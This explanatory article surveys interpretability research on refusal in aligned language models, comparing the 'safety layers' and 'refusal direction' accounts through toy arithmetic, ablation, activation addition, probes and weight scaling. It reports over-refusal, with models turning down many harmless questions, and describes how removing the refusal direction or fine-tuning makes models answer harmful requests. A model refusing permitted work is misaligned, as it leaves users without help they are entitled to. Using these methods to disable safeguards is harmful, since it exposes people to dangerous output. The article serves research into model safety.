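# Safety layers and the refusal direction in aligned language models

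## Refusal, layers and the residual stream

In research on language models, a refusal is a reply that declines the user's request. Developers build a chat model in two stages. They first train a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, which produces a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions and turn down harmful ones, which produces an aligned model. A base model does not refuse, and is likely to continue a question with another question. An aligned model will explain how locks work but decline to explain how to break into a secured building, and the refusal usually shows in the first few words of the reply.

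The second stage of training must have changed something in the network to cause this, and researchers disagree about what. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) places the recognition of harmful requests in a contiguous group of middle layers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identifies one direction in the network's internal activity that controls whether the model refuses. The question matters in practice because anyone can download the weights of an open model and train it further, which can weaken refusal even when the new data are harmless.

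### From the request to the first word of the reply

Before a user's request reaches the network, software inserts it into a chat template, a fixed frame of text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues used a template with a short preamble, the heading "Instruction", the request, and the heading "Response" followed by a colon. A tokeniser splits this text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the network looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. Embeddings have hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

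The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that both papers examine, has 32 of them, numbered 0 to 31. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which works on each token position separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. In symbols, one layer does the following at token position $i$:

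$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation, the value of the stream on entry to layer $l$, and $\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}$ is its value between the two blocks. The attention term covers positions 1 to $i$ because a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The equation omits a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each block. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the model picks its first output token from them. The software appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

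The additive structure of the residual stream matters for the study of refusal in two ways. First, the final activation is the sum of the embedding and every block's contribution, so a researcher can split the score of an output token such as "I" or "Sorry" into contributions from individual components, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) do in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Second, whatever a layer writes to the stream, by adding to it along some direction, stays there for later layers to read unless some component cancels it. A component reads a direction when its output depends on how much of that direction the stream contains. Li and colleagues and Arditi and colleagues both work with this fixed sum, but some recent designs, such as those described in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), learn how heavily to weight each earlier output.

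The last token of the template above is the colon after "Response", whatever the user has asked. Its embedding is therefore the same vector for a request about bombs and a request about bread, as Li and colleagues point out. Yet the stream at this position determines the first token of the reply. The equation shows that the first difference can only enter through attention, which draws on the tokens of the request, because the feed-forward block at layer 0 would give identical outputs for identical inputs. Later blocks then enlarge, reshape or erase this difference. The layers therefore produce any gap between harmful and harmless requests at the last position, and a researcher can track it from a starting value of exactly zero.

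The same holds for every template token that comes after the request. Arditi and colleagues call these the post-instruction tokens and search only among them. They use each model's own template, in which these tokens typically close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Li and colleagues repeated their activation comparison using the models' own templates and saw only minor changes.

### Directions, projections and cosine similarity

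An activation is a list of numbers, and there is no particular reason to expect any one of them to represent "harmful". Elhage and colleagues explain that rotating the whole stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior, so no single coordinate has a special status. Researchers therefore look for directions, which may run at any angle to the coordinates.

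Suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates. Let the average activation over harmful requests be $(4, 3)$ and the average over harmless ones be $(1, -1)$. The difference in means is $r = (3, 4)$, which points from the harmless average to the harmful one. Its length is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, and dividing by this length gives the unit vector $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has the same direction as $r$ and length 1.

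The projection of an activation $x$ onto $\hat{r}$ measures how far $x$ extends along that direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, which for the harmful average is $4 \times 0.6 + 3 \times 0.8 = 4.8$. Cosine similarity divides the projection by the length of $x$, here 5, which gives 0.96. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions) and does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

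| Activation | Coordinates | Projection onto $\hat{r}$ | Cosine similarity with $\hat{r}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful average | (4, 3) | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| Harmless average | (1, −1) | −0.2 | −0.14 |
| Harmful average, doubled | (8, 6) | 9.6 | 0.96 |
| Harmful average after directional ablation | (1.12, −0.84) | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless average after directional ablation | (1.12, −0.84) | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show directional ablation, which subtracts an activation's component along $\hat{r}$, giving $x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$. The two averages land on the same point because they differed only along $r$. Activation addition instead adds $r$ to an activation. Adding it to the harmless average gives $(1, -1) + (3, 4) = (4, 3)$, the harmful average. In a real model, individual requests scatter around their averages, so neither operation makes individual harmful and harmless activations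 match exactly.

Cosine similarity has two uses in this literature. Arditi and colleagues compare an activation with a fixed direction, while Li and colleagues compare the activations of two requests to measure how far the model has separated them. Li and colleagues also convert the cosines into angles, because equal changes in cosine don't correspond to equal changes in angle. A fall in cosine from 1 to 0.96 increases the angle by 16 degrees, but a fall from 0.14 to 0.10 increases it by only about 2 degrees.

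### How researchers score a refusal

The easiest way to detect a refusal is to search the reply for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues let each model write up to 512 tokens and counted the reply as a refusal if any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" or "I cannot", appeared anywhere in it. Li and colleagues observed that each of their models opens its refusals with a few fixed phrases, so the first 4 to 8 tokens are enough to tell whether it will answer.

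A faster method generates no text at all. One lists the tokens with which a given model begins its refusals, adds up the probabilities $p_t$ that the model assigns to them as its first output token, and takes the log-odds:

$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in R} p_t, \qquad \text{refusal metric} = \log \frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

The metric is zero when refusal tokens have half of the probability, and positive when they have more. For the Gemma and Llama-3 models, the list $R$ has a single entry, the token "I" that opens "I cannot". This is a crude proxy, since a willing answer can also begin with "I". Arditi and colleagues used the metric to choose among candidate directions and to filter their validation and test requests, dropping harmful requests with a negative score and harmless requests with a positive one. The filter gives a clean contrast, but it also removes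 the harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses.

Finally, a judge model can read the reply and rate its content. Arditi and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a Meta model trained to detect harmful text, to label each reply safe or unsafe. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 (the model declines or changes the subject) to 5 (it fully carries out the prohibited request). They also report a harmful rate, the share of 520 harmful requests that the model does not refuse. Before any alteration, their four models had harmful rates between 0.77% and 5.77%.

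Phrase counts and judges can classify the same reply differently. Arditi and colleagues give examples from models whose refusal direction they had removed. One model, asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, explained that the Earth is round. Another, asked for a bomb-making tutorial, produced something close to a recipe for bath salts. Neither reply contains a refusal phrase, but the judge rated both safe. A third model began with "As an AI language model, I cannot" and then outlined how to break into a chemical or biological synthesis facility. The phrase count scored this reply as a refusal, while the judge rated it unsafe.

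Damage to the model is another source of error. When Li and colleagues multiplied the weights of layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.5, the model answered "How to kill time?" by repeating one sentence about a smile. A count of refusal phrases would record that as compliance, and a judge would presumably rate it harmless. A fall in refusals after an intervention is therefore weak evidence on its own, but it is much stronger when harmful content also rises and the model can still do ordinary tasks.

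Aligned models also refuse some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Li and colleagues call this over-refusal "over-rejection"; their example is "How to kill the process", a routine question about computers. They assembled 721 harmless questions containing dangerous-sounding verbs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 139 of them, Llama-2-7b-chat 169 and Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, a small Microsoft model, 270. Over-refusal is a more sensitive measure of an intervention's effect than refusal of harmful requests. A well-aligned model already refuses nearly every harmful request, so that count can barely increase, whereas the number of over-refusals can rise or fall substantially.

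### The two accounts

According to Li and colleagues, an aligned model processes a request in three stages. The earliest layers attend mostly to function words such as "how" and "the" and treat harmful and normal requests alike. A contiguous run of middle layers, called the safety layers, then distinguishes the two, and the remaining layers process the meaning of the request in detail. The safety layers are layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7b-chat and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini, all of which have 32 layers. In Gemma-2b-it, which has 18 layers, they are layers 6 to 11. The evidence comes from comparing activations layer by layer and from scaling the weights of chosen layers. Because base models showed no comparable gap between harmful and normal requests, Li and colleagues conclude that alignment training creates the safety layers.

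Arditi and colleagues locate refusal in the content of the residual stream. In each of 13 chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they found a difference-in-means vector that controls refusal. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer many harmful ones. They infer that this single direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. They call it the "refusal direction" because of its effect, but note that it might represent harm or danger instead. They disagree with Li and colleagues about base models. They found that harmful requests already line up with the direction before alignment training, which suggests that the training only connects it to refusal. Later work, including *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), disputes that a single direction covers every kind of refusal.

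Arditi and colleagues took each model's refusal direction from one layer and one token position. They computed a candidate vector for every layer and every post-instruction token and kept the one that worked best, which came from layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B, layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B, and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. A common paraphrase of the second account, that the refusal direction runs equally through all the layers, is therefore inaccurate. They added the vector only at the layer it came from, but removed it at every layer, after each attention block and each feed-forward block, and at every token position.

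Ablating the refusal direction at every layer does not show that it is present at every layer. Where an activation has no component along $\hat{r}$, ablation changes nothing. Ablating at every layer prevents any layer from writing the direction back after an earlier removal, but the result would look the same if only a few middle layers ever wrote it. At the post-instruction tokens, the direction cannot be equally present at every layer, because harmful and harmless requests start with identical embeddings there and so have identical projections onto any direction.

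*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes that a direction fixed at one layer can still be followed through the whole stream, because all layers share the same vector space. How much the direction separates at each depth has to be measured. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found the widest separation at layers 11 and 17 of the model it examined, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes a new refusal direction for each layer it uses. *HARC* (2026) compared the refusal direction at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B with a separate direction for harmfulness. The two were most similar around layer 12 and became less similar between layers 20 and 28, so a vector that tracks both harm and refusal in the middle of the network may track only one of them near the end.

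## What each account predicts when a model is altered

When a direction separates harmful from harmless requests at layer 20, an earlier layer may have written that separation to the residual stream. The two accounts seem to conflict partly because a signal can be visible at one layer but originate in an earlier one. Arithmetic on a toy model with ten layers shows which experiments can distinguish the two accounts.

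### Two models with the same final signal

The toy model tracks a single number, the projection of the last token's activation onto the refusal direction. The number starts at 0, each layer adds something to it, and the model refuses if the final value exceeds 4. The toy's layers are numbered from 1 to 10, whereas real models' layers are numbered from 0.

In case A, a harmful request makes layers 4, 5 and 6 add 2 each, and the other seven add nothing. In case B, all ten layers add 0.6 each. Both models reach a total of 6 and refuse. Case A is a simple version of the band that Li and colleagues describe. In case B, the refusal direction exists, but no group of layers has a special role. Arditi and colleagues' claim that one direction controls refusal is true in both cases.

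The projection in case A rises to 2, 4 and then 6, where it stays through the last layer. A researcher who measured it after layer 9 would find it at full strength, although layer 9 added nothing to it. A direction written by a band of adjacent layers can therefore persist through the rest of the network, and in case A both accounts are correct. To find which layers wrote the direction, the researcher has to measure how much the projection rises from one layer to the next. In case B, the projection has reached only 3.6 after layer 6 and is still rising.

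One way to alter the toy model is to silence a layer, which sets its output to zero so that the stream passes through unchanged. Another is to remove the direction once, by applying directional ablation after a single layer. This resets the running total to 0, but later layers can still change it. The table assumes that each layer writes the same amount regardless of earlier changes.

| Intervention | Case A | Case B |
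|---|---|---|
| None | 6, refuses | 6, refuses |
| Silence layers 4 to 6 | 0, answers | 4.2, refuses |
| Silence layers 7 to 9 | 6, refuses | 4.2, refuses |
| Silence every layer except 4 to 6 | 6, refuses | 1.8, answers |
| Remove the direction once, after layer 3 | 6, refuses | 4.2, refuses |
| Remove the direction once, after layer 6 | 0, answers | 2.4, answers |
| Remove the direction after every layer | 0, answers | 0, answers |

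Silencing layers 4 to 6 deletes the whole signal in case A, but in case B the other seven layers still write 7 × 0.6 = 4.2. Removing the direction after every layer deletes the signal in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

Counting refusals after a single removal cannot distinguish the two cases, whatever the depth of the removal. Both models refuse if the removal comes after layer 1, 2 or 3, and both answer if it comes later. Removal after layer 4, for example, leaves a final projection of 4 in case A and 3.6 in case B, and neither exceeds the threshold. The size of the final projection does distinguish the cases. As the removal point moves from layer 3 to layer 6, the projection drops from 6 to 0 in case A, but only from 4.2 to 2.4 in case B. A graded measure such as the log-odds of a refusal token would detect this difference.

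Activation addition has a similar weakness, because adding 6 along the refusal direction at any layer makes both models refuse a harmless request. The results differ only if the experimenter uses the difference-in-means vector at its natural length, as Arditi and colleagues do, because that length depends on the layer the vector came from. A vector from layer 6 has length 6 in case A, which is enough to induce refusal, but its length is 3.6 in case B, where only vectors from layer 7 onwards are long enough.

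### When later layers restore the signal

Damaging one layer can change how much later layers write. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as ones about which sport a named athlete plays. They ablated one attention or feed-forward block at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later block contributed to the score of the intact model's top-scoring token.

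In their worked examples, attention layer 20 contributed far more to this score after they ablated an earlier attention layer. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the preferred token's score, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes together offset about 70% of the drop in the score. The model was trained without dropout, a method that disables parts of a network at random during training, so dropout does not explain this robustness.

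Case C adds this behaviour to the toy model. Layers 4 to 6 write 2 each, as in case A. If the total is below 6 on a harmful request, layers 7 to 10 write up to 2 each until it reaches 6. Removing the direction once after layer 6 now fails, because layers 7, 8 and 9 bring the total back to 6. Removing it after every layer still works. Silencing layers 4 to 6 also fails, although these layers wrote the entire signal in the unaltered model.

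McGrath and colleagues distinguish between a component's direct and total effects in this situation. The direct effect is what the component's own output contributes while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is the change in the model's output once later components have reacted. In case A, the direct and total effects of layers 4 to 6 are both 6. In case C, their direct effect is still 6, but their total effect is 0. Silencing experiments measure total effects, so a layer may normally contribute to refusal even if the model still refuses without it.

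Partial repair makes cases B and C even harder to tell apart. If layers 7 to 10 restored 70% of a loss of 6, silencing layers 4 to 6 would leave 4.2, the same value as in case B. The experimenter therefore has to measure the later layers during the intervention. They still write 0.6 each in case B, but write more than they did in the intact model in case C.

Repair also requires a second source of information. In McGrath and colleagues' equation for self-repair, the replacement signal depends on both the original input and the damaged value. For layers 7 to 10 to write the refusal signal again, they must read that the request is harmful from somewhere else, such as another token position or another direction in the stream. If the experimenter removes the refusal direction at every position after layer 6 and it returns, another direction must have carried the information. A single direction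 could still control refusal in that case, even though another direction also carries information about harmfulness.

McGrath and colleagues' results do not settle whether refusal behaves like case C, because they studied factual recall, ablated whole blocks, and left open whether individual directions recover in the same way. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) compares removing the refusal direction at one layer with removing it at all layers. On 64 harmful prompts, removal at layer 15 lowered the mean refusal log-odds from 4.943 to −4.064, and removal at all layers lowered them to −12.642. Converted to probabilities, these means fall from about 99% to under 2% after the single-layer removal, so later layers did not restore refusal as case C describes. The further drop after removal at all layers suggests that layers after 15 write some of the signal, but the two figures cannot show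 whether they do so routinely, as in case B, or in response to the removal.

### When later layers cancel the signal

A signal could also disappear without any intervention. Elhage and colleagues expected components to compete for space in the residual stream, because a single feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space by reading what an earlier layer wrote and writing its negative.

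Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) later found this kind of cancellation in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, they computed the cosine similarity between the outputs of adjacent layers over about 100,000 tokens. The average in those five families was about −0.2, so if two outputs have equal length, the second cancels a fifth of the first. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, where most of the proposed safety layers lie. It did not appear in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Li and colleagues found safety layers in a Phi model too, so these layers are unlikely to be a by-product of the cancellation.

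Patrawala and colleagues then changed a layer's output and observed the effect on the next layer. When they doubled the output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they deleted it, the next layer often wrote in the deleted direction instead, most clearly in early layers. This resembles the repair in case C, although they caution that such extreme changes put a model in states that never occur in normal use.

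Patrawala and colleagues also found that the cancellation was selective. They used a linear approximation of how a layer responds to small changes in its input, and found that the main components of the previous layer's output fell into two clusters. The next layer cancelled an added amount almost completely along directions in one cluster and increased it by about half along directions in the other. In the toy example, a vector of length 6 would shrink to nothing in the first case and grow to 9 in the second. They did not test refusal, but a single addition of the refusal direction changes the behaviour of real models, so the next layer evidently does not cancel all of it.

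In the toy example, a direction visible after one layer may therefore be partly gone after the next. If layer 6 wrote 4 and layer 7 wrote −2, case A would still end at 6, but a measurement after layer 6 would be 8. Silencing only layer 7 would then strengthen refusal, even though layer 7 helps set the normal level of refusal.

### Why scaling too many layers can weaken refusal

The toy model so far also ignores normalisation, which makes a block's input closer to the share of the stream that lies along the refusal direction than to the raw projection. This affects the logic of the scaling test, in which Li and colleagues multiply the weights of a range of layers by a constant and count over-refusals. They expect the count to rise as the range includes more safety layers and to fall once it includes other layers, because safety-related weights then make up a smaller proportion of the amplified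 weights.

There would be no such fall in the simple version of case A. Multiplying the output of layers 4 to 6 by 1.2 gives 7.2, and extending the range to layer 7, which writes nothing, leaves the result at 7.2. Suppose every layer also writes 0.8 along a second direction, at right angles to the refusal direction and unrelated to refusal. The final activation is then $(6, 8)$, which has length 10, and the refusal share is $6/10 = 0.6$. Scaling layers 4 and 5 raises the share to 0.633. Scaling layers 4 to 6, the range that matches the band, raises it to its peak of 0.647. Scaling layers 4 to 7 lowers it to 0.640, since layer 7 lengthens the activation without adding to the refusal signal.

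In case B each layer writes 0.6 along the refusal direction and 0.8 along the other, so scaling any range of layers leaves the share at 0.6. A peak is therefore evidence that some layers write proportionally more of the refusal signal than others, but not that the layers outside the peak write none. The same rescaling makes case B even more resistant to silencing. Without layers 4 to 6, its final activation is $(4.2, 5.6)$, which has length 7, so the share is still 0.6.

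### Locating a function and changing it

Both accounts rest largely on interventions that change behaviour. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a successful intervention shows where a function is located, using factual knowledge as the case. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, and located each one with causal tracing. This method adds random noise to the embeddings of the fact's subject, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. It then copies activations from a run without noise into a few neighbouring layers. If this restores the answer, those layers hold information about the fact.

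They next used ROME, an editing method that changes one weight matrix in one feed-forward block, to make the model give a false answer. Editing success had almost no relationship to the tracing results, whereas if location determined where to edit, edits should have worked best at the layers that tracing had identified. At layer 6, the method's usual target, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer they tried except the last.

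Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing results never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what many other layers contribute. In Case A, for example, if someone retrains layer 8 to write −3 on harmful requests, the final projection falls to 3 and the model answers, even though layer 8 had no role in refusal before.

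Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, adapted methods from alignment training to find the best possible edit at a chosen location. In their example, the editing evidence for one location looked strong, yet the best edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful local edit provides "little to no evidence" that the location encodes the behaviour.

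These results affect some experiments on refusal more than others. An edit that adds new content can succeed anywhere in the stream, as the change to layer 8 does. Silencing a layer adds no content, so silencing layer 8 in the original case A would have no effect. The main weakness of silencing is that repair can hide a layer's contribution, though repair cannot easily make a layer seem to contribute when it doesn't. But silencing can also damage the model in ways unrelated to refusal.

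Hase and colleagues also complain that many researchers edit only the location they already favour, and so never learn whether other locations would work as well. Li and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing different ranges of layers. Arditi and colleagues chose each model's vector by how well it worked in interventions, which identifies a good layer to extract the vector from but does not show which layers produced it. Hase and colleagues limit their conclusions to short English statements of fact and to the methods they tried. They do not regard the tracing results as wrong, but think that tracing and editing answer different questions.

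### Predictions that separate the accounts

Case B has a single refusal direction but no band. A model can also have a band without depending on a single direction, as in case D. There, layers 4 to 6 each write 2 along the refusal direction and 2 along a second, perpendicular direction, and the model refuses if either projection exceeds 4. Silencing these layers stops refusal, but removing the refusal direction after every layer does not, because the projection onto the second direction is still 6. Adding the refusal direction to a harmless request induces refusal, so in case D that direction is sufficient for refusal but not necessary.

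The accounts conflict only if each makes a stronger claim. A strong band claim would be that refusal needs the computation of these particular layers and that no single vector can replace it. A strong direction claim would be that refusal depends only on the final projection onto one direction, whichever layers wrote it. Neither group goes quite that far. Li and colleagues define the safety layers as the most important layers for security, which allows other layers to contribute, and Arditi and colleagues describe their work as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how best to extract the direction. The strong versions are useful because they predict different results in specific experiments.

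| Experiment | Strong band claim | Strong direction claim |
|---|---|---|
| Silence the band, then add the lost projection back after it | The model answers | The model refuses |
| Leave the band intact, but remove the direction after every layer | At least some refusal survives | The model answers |
| Change the band's output only at right angles to the direction | Refusal weakens | Refusal stays the same |
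| Silence equally many layers outside the band | The model refuses | The result depends on how much of the direction those layers write |
| Freeze the band and fine-tune the other layers | The model refuses | The result depends on the final projection after training |

The experiment in the first row is the most direct because it removes the layers but keeps the signal. It also avoids the ambiguity of case C, as long as the experimenter fixes the projection at its normal value so that later repair cannot raise it.

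Predicting the effect of freezing layers requires an assumption about what fine-tuning does to the others. Suppose it halves whatever each unfrozen layer writes. With layers 4 to 6 frozen, the model in case A stays at 6 and refuses, while the model in case B falls to 1.8 + 2.1 = 3.9 and answers. With layers 7 to 9 frozen instead, case A falls to 3 and case B again to 3.9, so both models answer. Under this assumption, the position of the frozen layers matters only in case A. But fine-tuning could also train layers 7 to 10 to write −0.75 each. The model in case A would then end at 3 and answer, even with layers 4 to 6 frozen. If freezing a band protects refusal in a real model, the experiment supports the joint claim that the band contributes much of the signal and that ordinary fine-tuning does not train the remaining layers to cancel it.

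## Comparing internal activations layer by layer

The least intrusive way to look for safety layers is to record an unaltered model's activations on different requests. Li and colleagues began this way and found that the activations for harmful and normal requests diverge in the middle of the network. Other researchers trained classifiers on the same kind of activations and could tell the two types of request apart within the first few layers, even in base models. Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from how each group measured separation.

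### The angle between pairs of requests

Li and colleagues put 100 normal and 100 harmful requests with different meanings into the same template. At every layer they recorded the vector at the last position, before the model had generated anything. They then drew 500 random pairs of each of three kinds: two normal requests, two harmful requests, or one of each. For each pair they computed the cosine similarity between the two vectors at every layer, which gives a curve across the depth of the network, and they averaged the curves for each kind of pair. They did this for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-7b-chat, gemma-2b-it and Phi-3-mini.

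Pairs of harmful requests stayed similar throughout, which Li and colleagues connect to the fixed phrases that open most refusals. Mixed pairs diverged the most, further than two normal requests on unrelated subjects. To isolate this extra divergence, they converted the cosines to angles and subtracted one from the other:

$$g^{(k)} = \operatorname{avg}\Big[\angle\big(v_n^{k}, v_m^{k}\big) - \angle\big(v_n^{k}, v_{n'}^{k}\big)\Big]$$

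Here $v^k$ is the vector at layer $k$, $n$ and $n'$ are normal requests, and $m$ is a harmful one. The subtraction is necessary because two requests on different topics produce different activations even if both are harmless. When $g$ is zero, a harmful request is on average no further from a normal one than another normal request is.

In all four models, the gap is close to zero in the first few layers, begins to widen in the middle layers, grows faster, and then levels off. Li and colleagues use the layers where the gap widens only as a first estimate of the safety layers, which they refine by scaling weights. They acknowledge that a cosine discards much of the information in the vectors, and that an average curve only approximates how a model processes individual pairs.

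The pattern also appears in models from other developers. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Safety Representation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, again with 500 pairs of each kind. The gap was nearly zero in the earliest layers, rose steeply from the middle layers and then stabilised. The normal requests came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones were jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get past a model's refusals. Jailbreak prompts tend to be longer and odder than everyday instructions, so some of the gap may reflect style.

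### What the angle can hide

To interpret such a curve, suppose that at some layer every activation has a shared component of length 8 and an individual component of length 6 whose direction differs for each request. Harmful requests also have a component of length $h$ in a direction common to all of them. All these directions are perpendicular to one another. The cosine between two normal requests is then $64/100 = 0.64$, an angle of 50.21 degrees. Between a normal and a harmful request, the cosine is $64 / \big(10\sqrt{100 + h^2}\big)$.

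| Harm component $h$ | Angle, normal and harmful | Gap | Accuracy of a classifier that uses only the harm component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.45° | 0.24° | 100% |
| 3 | 52.19° | 1.98° | 100% |
| 6 | 56.72° | 6.51° | 100% |

At $h = 1$ the gap would be too small to see on a plot, yet the harm component is already enough to identify every harmful request. The average angle mixes this one consistent difference with all the differences between individual requests.

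The shape of the curve can mislead too. A small harm component affects the angle roughly in proportion to its square, so tripling $h$ from 1 to 3 makes the gap about eight times as large. If each layer added the same amount to $h$ and left the other components alone, the curve would look flat at first and then seem to rise suddenly. The curve can also be flat in the later layers while they keep adding to the harm component, as long as the other components grow in proportion. Doubling all three, for example, leaves every angle unchanged. The two bends in the curve therefore need not mark the first and last layers that add to the harm component.

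### Probes in the early layers

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label, such as whether the request was harmful. Training gives each coordinate its own weight, so a probe can detect a small but consistent difference that barely changes the average cosine similarity.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained probes on every layer of base and aligned models from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes were a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with a flat boundary, and a neural network with one layer of 100 neurons. The harmful questions came from three public collections, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. Zhou and colleagues drew 500 samples and held back 30% for testing.

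Both probes did little better than guessing on the embeddings, which is expected if the last token is always the same. Accuracy approached 80% after layer 0 and passed 95% a few layers later, in both base and aligned models. Zhou and colleagues also tested the probes on a harder task, distinguishing normal requests, plain harmful requests and jailbreak prompts, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The table gives the probes' accuracies for three aligned models.

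| Model | Probe | Embedding | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | SVM | 31.3% | 85.3% | 90.9% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Neural network | 32.9% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SVM | 31.3% | 75.8% | 85.6% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Neural network | 32.9% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | SVM | 31.3% | 31.8% | 61.3% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
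| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Neural network | 32.9% | 97.3% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.1% |

In both Llama models, the probes are almost perfect by layer 3, while the safety layers that Li and colleagues identified begin at layer 6. In the Mistral rows, accuracy depends heavily on the classifier. At layer 0, the neural network is right 97% of the time, while the SVM is no better than chance.

Zhou and colleagues also plotted the activations with t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close, without using the labels. In most models, a clear boundary appeared only after 8 or 9 layers. Like the average cosine, t-SNE depends on overall distances, so larger differences hide a small one. The early-layer and mid-layer results can therefore both be correct. Information that distinguishes the two sets of requests is available almost immediately but becomes a large part of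 the activation only later.

### Harm, wording or source

Zhou and colleagues' probe reaches 97% at layer 0, which may be because the two sets of questions use different words rather than because, as they conclude, models judge early on whether a request is ethical. After a single attention block, the last position can hold little more than a weighted mixture of the separate tokens' embeddings. A filter that searched for words like "bomb" and "hack" would presumably do well on these questions too.

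A control experiment by Zhou and colleagues strengthens this doubt. They trained probes to tell the normal questions written by GPT-4 from those written by Claude. All the questions were harmless and their topics were very similar, but accuracy still averaged between 94% and 97% across the layers, depending on the model and the probe. Claude's questions were longer, at about 14 tokens against 10, but they could not confirm that length explained the result. In their main experiment, the harmful and normal questions also came from different sources, so a probe could have scored well by detecting the source.

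Their other control uses random labels to test whether the probes merely overfit. Accuracy mostly fell to about 50%, as expected, but it stayed at 66% to 67% for Mistral and Llama-3 models with the chat template. Zhou and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the design of these models' attention blocks. However, no architecture can make random labels predictable on unseen questions, so an uneven split between the two classes seems a more likely cause.

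Over-refusal prompts offer a better test because their wording is alarming but their content is harmless. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, then applied them to 100 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. The probes could not distinguish the over-refusal prompts from the harmful ones, and a repeat with 1,000 prompts of each kind gave the same result. In a separate comparison of cosines, the over-refusal prompts in all three models were also closer to harmful prompts than ordinary requests were.

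These probes were evidently not detecting actual harm. They may have been detecting dangerous-sounding words or the upcoming refusal, since Zhang and colleagues used only harmful and over-refusal prompts that the model refused, and only benign prompts that it answered. Testing the probes separately on alarming but harmless prompts that the model answers would help distinguish these two explanations.

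### Whether alignment creates the separation

Li and colleagues also ran their paired comparison on the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7b and gemma-2b. They could not include Phi-3 because Microsoft has not released a base version. The curves for normal pairs and mixed pairs showed no noticeable gap at any layer. They say this fits with base models' inability to tell harmful requests from normal ones, and conclude that the safety layers are a direct result of alignment.

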